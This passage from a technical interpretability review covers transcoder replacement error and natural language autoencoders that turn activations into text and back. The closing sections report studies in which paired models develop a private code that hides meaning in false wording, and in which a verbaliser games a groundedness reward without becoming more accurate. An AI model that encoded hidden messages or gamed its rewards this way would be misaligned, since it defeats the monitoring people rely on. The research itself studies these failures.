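Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the block at layer $\ell$. This design shortens the chains, because a feature for Copenhagen found in layer 1 can contribute to later layers without the dictionary having to detect it again. The drawback is that the original model may compute the feature step by step, and the replacement would then reach a similar output through a different computation.

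The largest cross-layer transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When it replaced all the feedforward blocks and attention ran as usual, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the match on ordinary text would probably be higher. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, matched less often.

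Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, using a dictionary of 589,824 features across 12 layers, with 79 active on average. Goodfire considers this consistent with Ameisen and colleagues' result. Neither percentage can be converted into nats, because a replacement can keep the same top token while giving it a much lower probability, or change the top token when two were almost equally likely.

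In a joint replication by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all of GPT-2's feedforward blocks with per-layer transcoders that had linear shortcuts. The KL divergence between the original and modified models' predictions was 0.33 nats. If the next tokens followed the original model's predictions, this would raise perplexity by 39%. The divergence averages 0.028 nats per layer, more than three times each layer's share of a total budget of 0.1 nats.

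The shortcuts reduced each layer's reconstruction error but didn't clearly improve the replacement score, which is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the input through features rather than reconstruction errors. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the shortcuts carry errors from earlier layers forward. If so, the same problem could arise when extending Paulo and Belrose's experiment to more layers, since their transcoder also has a shortcut.

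The damage was much greater in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which studied a version of Pythia 410M adapted to predict cell types. Replacing all its feedforward blocks with transcoders raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63 nats, while removing the blocks raised it to 12.67. The transcoders therefore avoided 79% of the increase in loss caused by removal, but perplexity was still 8.6 times as high as in the original model. The transcoders were trained on only 60 million tokens, so better-trained ones might do much less damage.

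### When the errors are added back

To analyze a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add each layer's reconstruction error back into the replacement model as a constant. This correction makes the model's outputs match the original's exactly, so the match doesn't show that the features alone are sufficient.

The corrected model is still useful for testing how errors spread through the layers. Its initial error is zero, so if a small disturbance affects it differently from the original model, the difference must come from how its layers transform the disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed features in both models while holding attention patterns fixed. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

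The mismatch grew considerably over the following layers. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues think this may be because the corrected model doesn't recompute the normalisation of the stream. If so, errors might grow less in an uncorrected replacement, which does recompute it. Per-layer transcoders were more accurate one layer after the disturbance, but their largest versions accumulated errors slightly faster after that.

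### Training the layers together

Most dictionaries learn to reconstruct activations from the unmodified model, so training never exposes them to the errors they would receive in a complete replacement. Lindsey and colleagues tried to fix this with GPT-2's transcoders by putting them all into the model at once and training them further to reduce both the KL divergence and the reconstruction error. The divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20 nats while the average unexplained variance stayed at about 23%, so the errors did less harm to the output without getting smaller.

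The replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the lower divergence didn't make the computation easier to trace through features. The test didn't measure whether the tuned features were still as easy to explain, which would also matter for simulation.

Similar tuning helps single dictionaries. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, cut the loss increase by 20–50% with a short final stage of training on KL divergence and squared error. Several other forms of tuning gave about the same benefit, and combining them didn't add to it, which suggests that they all correct the same error. A reduction of that size would leave Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 dictionary with a loss increase of 0.04 to 0.065 nats, still five to eight times the allowance for one of 12 layers.

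Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that a replacement can preserve predictions better even when it reconstructs the activations worse. They kept only the most active neurons in each feedforward block and added a linear correction to the block's output. After they trained the corrections on both reconstruction and KL divergence, the neurons had lower KL divergence than transcoders in several model families but left more variance unexplained. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the transcoders apparently were not tuned in this way.

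Neurons could be easier to simulate in one respect, because there are fewer of them. Each block of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 neuron features if positive and negative activations are counted separately, while one of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied has 262,000 features. With 50 features active at a time, a simulator would need a specificity of 99.76% for the neurons, instead of 99.98% for the transcoder, to keep false positives from outnumbering the active features. But the neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder features only at their strongest activations, and their scores fell noticeably when the test included weaker ones.

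A dictionary can also learn from the replacement model's own activations. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this in every layer, so each adapter receives input that already reflects the errors of the others. But the adapters only have to account for the difference between a base model and its reasoning version, and the base model's feedforward blocks still compute the rest.

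Chaining dictionaries from the start of training is harder. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) initially fed one dictionary's reconstruction through a feedforward block and into a second dictionary. Training was unstable because every change to the first dictionary also changed the second one's training data. Giving the block its real input stabilized training, but then the second dictionary never learned to handle the first one's errors.

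Even the tuned GPT-2 transcoders raise the loss by 0.2 nats, twice a limit of 0.1. If the limit were 0.3 nats, simulation could add another 0.1, or 0.0083 per layer. Before tuning, 22.6% unexplained variance raised the loss by an average of 0.028 nats per layer. At the same rate, simulation could lose about another 7% of the variance in each block, so the explained share would have to be around 91% in all 12. On/off predictions explain too little, at most 80% when the coefficient of variation is 0.5.

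### Would a fully simulated model be unusable?

Paulo and Belrose simulated a single block because they thought rewriting all of them would probably make Pythia 160M completely unusable. They did not test this, and nobody appears to have tested it since. One reason may be the number of predictions required. With 32,768 features in each of 12 layers, simulating one token takes about 393,000 predictions, and a 64-token passage takes about 25 million. The 327 million predictions in their transcoder test would cover only 13 such passages.

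The dictionaries alone probably wouldn't make the model unusable. Replacing all the blocks of GPT-2 small, which is about the same size as Pythia 160M, produces a divergence of 0.33 nats. That is a serious loss, but it leaves most of GPT-2 small's predictive ability intact.

The poor performance of the simulated features is a stronger reason to expect failure. In the Pythia test they worked about as well as setting the block's output to zero, and zeroing every block is far worse than zeroing one. Without its feedforward blocks, the single-cell model had a loss of 12.67 nats, higher than the 10.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens. A simulator with the same accuracy in every layer could do similar damage. Scaling the simulated values down to match their low precision would probably do less harm, but it would still remove most of what the blocks contribute.

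Errors would also accumulate as the rewritten model generates text, because each token it produces becomes part of its input, and once it chooses a different token, the two models continue from different texts. The KL divergence over a continuation is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over texts the original model would write. At 0.2 nats per token it reaches 20 nats after 100 tokens, so the two models would write recognisably different text, though the rewritten model's text wouldn't necessarily be bad. Nobody appears to have measured this with simulated features. The closest test may be *DifFRACT* (2026), which replaced all 32 feedforward blocks of an image generator with transcoders and compared the finished images after four denoising steps, each starting from the previous step's result.

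## Rebuilding an activation from a description of the whole vector

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes the whole vector at once instead of feature by feature, so it avoids the recall and specificity requirements of a dictionary. One language model turns an activation into a short text, and a second turns the text back into a vector. Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to three Claude models and several open ones. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at a very similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and called its outputs often plausible but very lossy.

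### Training the two models

The activation verbaliser and the activation reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser generates the description from a prompt in which the activation replaces one token's embedding, the vector that normally represents a token at the input. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt vector.

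An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because the original model never had to process a middle-layer activation as if it were a token. Training therefore starts with supervised examples. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

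The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of an activation $h$, the reconstructor rebuilds a vector $\hat{h}$ from each, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$ more likely. For the activation at "cups" in the recipe sentence, "a recipe that has just given a quantity and will name an ingredient next" would probably give a smaller error than "cooking". The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial behaviour helps keep the text readable, but the reward includes no check that the text is true.

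Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{E\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The supervised stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The score grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain of the same size takes several times more training.

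An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 is far higher than the under 0.1% of variance that on/off features would explain with the recall and specificity measured on Gemma. But it still leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's modest GPT-2 dictionary, using its true feature activations, left 14.9% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The comparison is rough because the models differ and NLAs work with activations scaled to length 1.

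This scaling also means that the text doesn't convey an activation's length, so anyone splicing in the rebuilt vector has to take the length from the real activation. The direction is also only approximate. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.866 between real and rebuilt activations for the released Qwen 2.5 7B NLA. For vectors of length 1, the squared error is $2(1-0.866) = 0.27$, so the error is about half as long as the activation.

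### Why this is an easier test

A simulator has to apply a fixed explanation to new text, whereas the verbaliser receives the activation that the reconstructor has to rebuild. It can write up to about 500 tokens about that activation alone, so its text is a compressed copy of the activation. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens could in principle carry 8,300 bits, while Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionary needs about 1,400 bits per activation. Readable prose carries much less than the maximum, but the length limit is still generous.

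The reconstructor outputs one vector and doesn't have to rule out every inactive feature, so specificity over 131,000 features is no longer necessary. A wrong phrase affects the result only as much as it changes that vector. The method also takes far fewer steps per activation, about 500 generated tokens compared with 32,768 separate predictions for Paulo and Belrose's transcoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

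However, each description applies to only one activation at one token. The verbaliser can't describe an activation until the original model has computed it, so an NLA can't replace that computation. It also doesn't produce feature explanations that a researcher could reuse on other text. Even a perfect score would show only that a text can hold the content of an activation, which is a much weaker result than predicting the activation from explanations fixed in advance.

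The reconstructor may also recompute the activation instead of decoding a description of it. It is a copy of the original model's earlier layers, so a description that quoted the passage would let it repeat much of the original calculation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on Qwen3 8B by training a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the passage, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. Quoting those tokens would therefore be enough to match some NLAs, and the 12-token reconstructor is a more demanding baseline than the average activation.

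Ordinary NLAs don't appear to rely mainly on quotation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes quoted whole sentences, but such quotation didn't dominate. In Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA, the descriptions repeated an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens from the passage. When they gave the verbaliser the activations at 12 neighbouring tokens, the average rose to 11.2.

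### Putting rebuilt vectors into the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions had any bearing on what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. They gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit, the likely rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt a vector from each version of the description, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the real activation:

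$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, the rabbit disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is a large change to the activation, since the added vector is at least half as long as the activation itself. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

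Steering is much less demanding than replacement because the real activation stays in place and any error that the two rebuilt vectors share cancels out in $\Delta$. Direct patching is closer to the splicing in earlier experiments. The researchers removed the real activation and inserted the vector from the edited description, scaled to the original length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planned rhyme.

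The patch could have failed on Opus even if the rebuilt vector was good. The plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, so patching one activation would leave most of it intact. The success on Haiku is also limited evidence, because getting the intended rhyme doesn't show that the rebuilt vector preserved the rest of the activation.

In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, then steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between the vectors rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions. The model gave odd answers more often than it did when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using, because the edit didn't insert the desired answer. But the behaviour depended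 on small details of the prompt and did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

### The missing loss figure

Nobody appears to have published the next-token loss or KL divergence when an NLA's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Neither can be calculated from the FVE. At an FVE of 0.8, the remaining error could do almost no damage if it misses the few directions that later layers are most sensitive to, or ruin the prediction if it falls mostly within them. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) also notes that geometric accuracy alone need not preserve the computation that follows. Measuring the loss or KL divergence directly would be fairly simple, since Anthropic has released trained NLAs for several open models.

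The closest available figure comes from a related method, the natural language transcoder. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes describing the change that a series of layers makes to the residual stream, and rebuilding that change from the text. The first experiment covered all 24 layers of Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. A teacher model saw the passage and the tokens that the layers had made more or less likely, and wrote the initial descriptions. Reinforcement learning then followed the NLA procedure. Hao measured the results on 5,000 held-out examples:

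| Measure | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of variance explained | 0.119 | 0.503 |
| KL divergence of the predictions (nats) | 5.57 | 2.22 |
| Same most likely token as the original | 11.9% | 29.5% |

A divergence of 2.22 nats corresponds to a perplexity about nine times as high, and is far above the 0.33 nats that result from replacing all of GPT-2's feedforward blocks with transcoders. But Hao's test is unusually hard, because the text has to convey everything the network adds to a token's embedding and no later layers remain to filter out errors. The verbaliser and reconstructor are also very small, and Hao plans to repeat the experiment with a model of 7 billion parameters.

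Hao also checked 100 descriptions. The prediction of what the model would do next was plausible in context in 48 of them, and the account of which tokens the layers had promoted or suppressed was correct in 48. Only 20 passed both checks, slightly fewer than the 23 expected if the two results were unrelated. The descriptions often identified the kind of continuation, such as a date, but got the specific continuation wrong. Even a correct description of all 24 layers gives only their net effect, not the steps in between.

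### Accurate vectors from false statements

A description can lead to a good reconstruction even when most of its statements are false. In one example, the passage gives a singer's stage name and real name. The NLA's description correctly conveys that the text is stating someone's real name, but offers three invented names. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model check such claims against the passages. For the four released NLAs they tested, the passages contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Another judge, given only the descriptions, could still pick the passage's true continuation out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

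These percentages cover only claims about what the passage says, not claims about the model's internal processing, which are much harder to check. If a description contains invented facts about a text that anyone can read, its claims about unobservable processing deserve at least as much suspicion.

False statements can help with reconstruction because they are often close to the truth. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a passage was about Korean historical records, and the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The title was wrong but still pointed the reconstructor towards the right subject. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than removing a false one, and removing a related false claim harmed it more than removing an unrelated one. True claims therefore tend to help reconstruction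 more, but the difference is too small to identify which claims are true.

With more training, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude NLAs, and an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose along with the FVE in three open models that Lek and colleagues trained. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that reconstruction tests only whether a text is enough to identify an activation.

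*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released NLA's reconstructor could match descriptions to their activations and whether it could tell true descriptions from false ones. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description matched it better than a description of another activation did. The original description matched better than a version with one claim falsified only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 pairs. But Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. NLAs make many false claims, so some pairs may have compared two false claims, which would push the result towards 50%.

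The two models could also develop a private code, in which false wording reliably stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that jointly trained pairs consistently did this in an artificial setting where the truth was known. The NLAs that Anthropic trained show little sign of it. Paraphrasing the Claude NLAs' descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and a similar rewrite made little difference in Denamganaï's test.

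### Attempts to make the descriptions truer

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to what the reward leaves out. For vectors of length 1, the reconstructor's best guess points in the direction of $\mu$, the average of all activations compatible with the description, and its expected squared error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left still average to zero, so the expected error stays at 2 and the description earns no extra reward, even though it is true and useful.

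Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" is now enough to identify the direction as right. Switching from ordinary training to Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen 2.5 7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus 8B. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text, though most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

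For the last 50 training steps, Bazzani and Mossing added an accuracy score to the reward. A language model produced the score by comparing each description with the passage and with several continuations sampled from the model. This substantially increased the share of accurate claims with little loss on most other tests, although the NLA became worse at detecting concepts injected into the activations. When the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

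Dingeto found another way to satisfy such a reward. Rewarding the verbaliser for claims grounded in the text raised its score by changing which sentences the measure counted, without making more of them grounded. Denamganaï suggests adding a term to the training objective that compares true descriptions with similar but false ones, so that training would penalise a wrong detail even when the overall theme is right.
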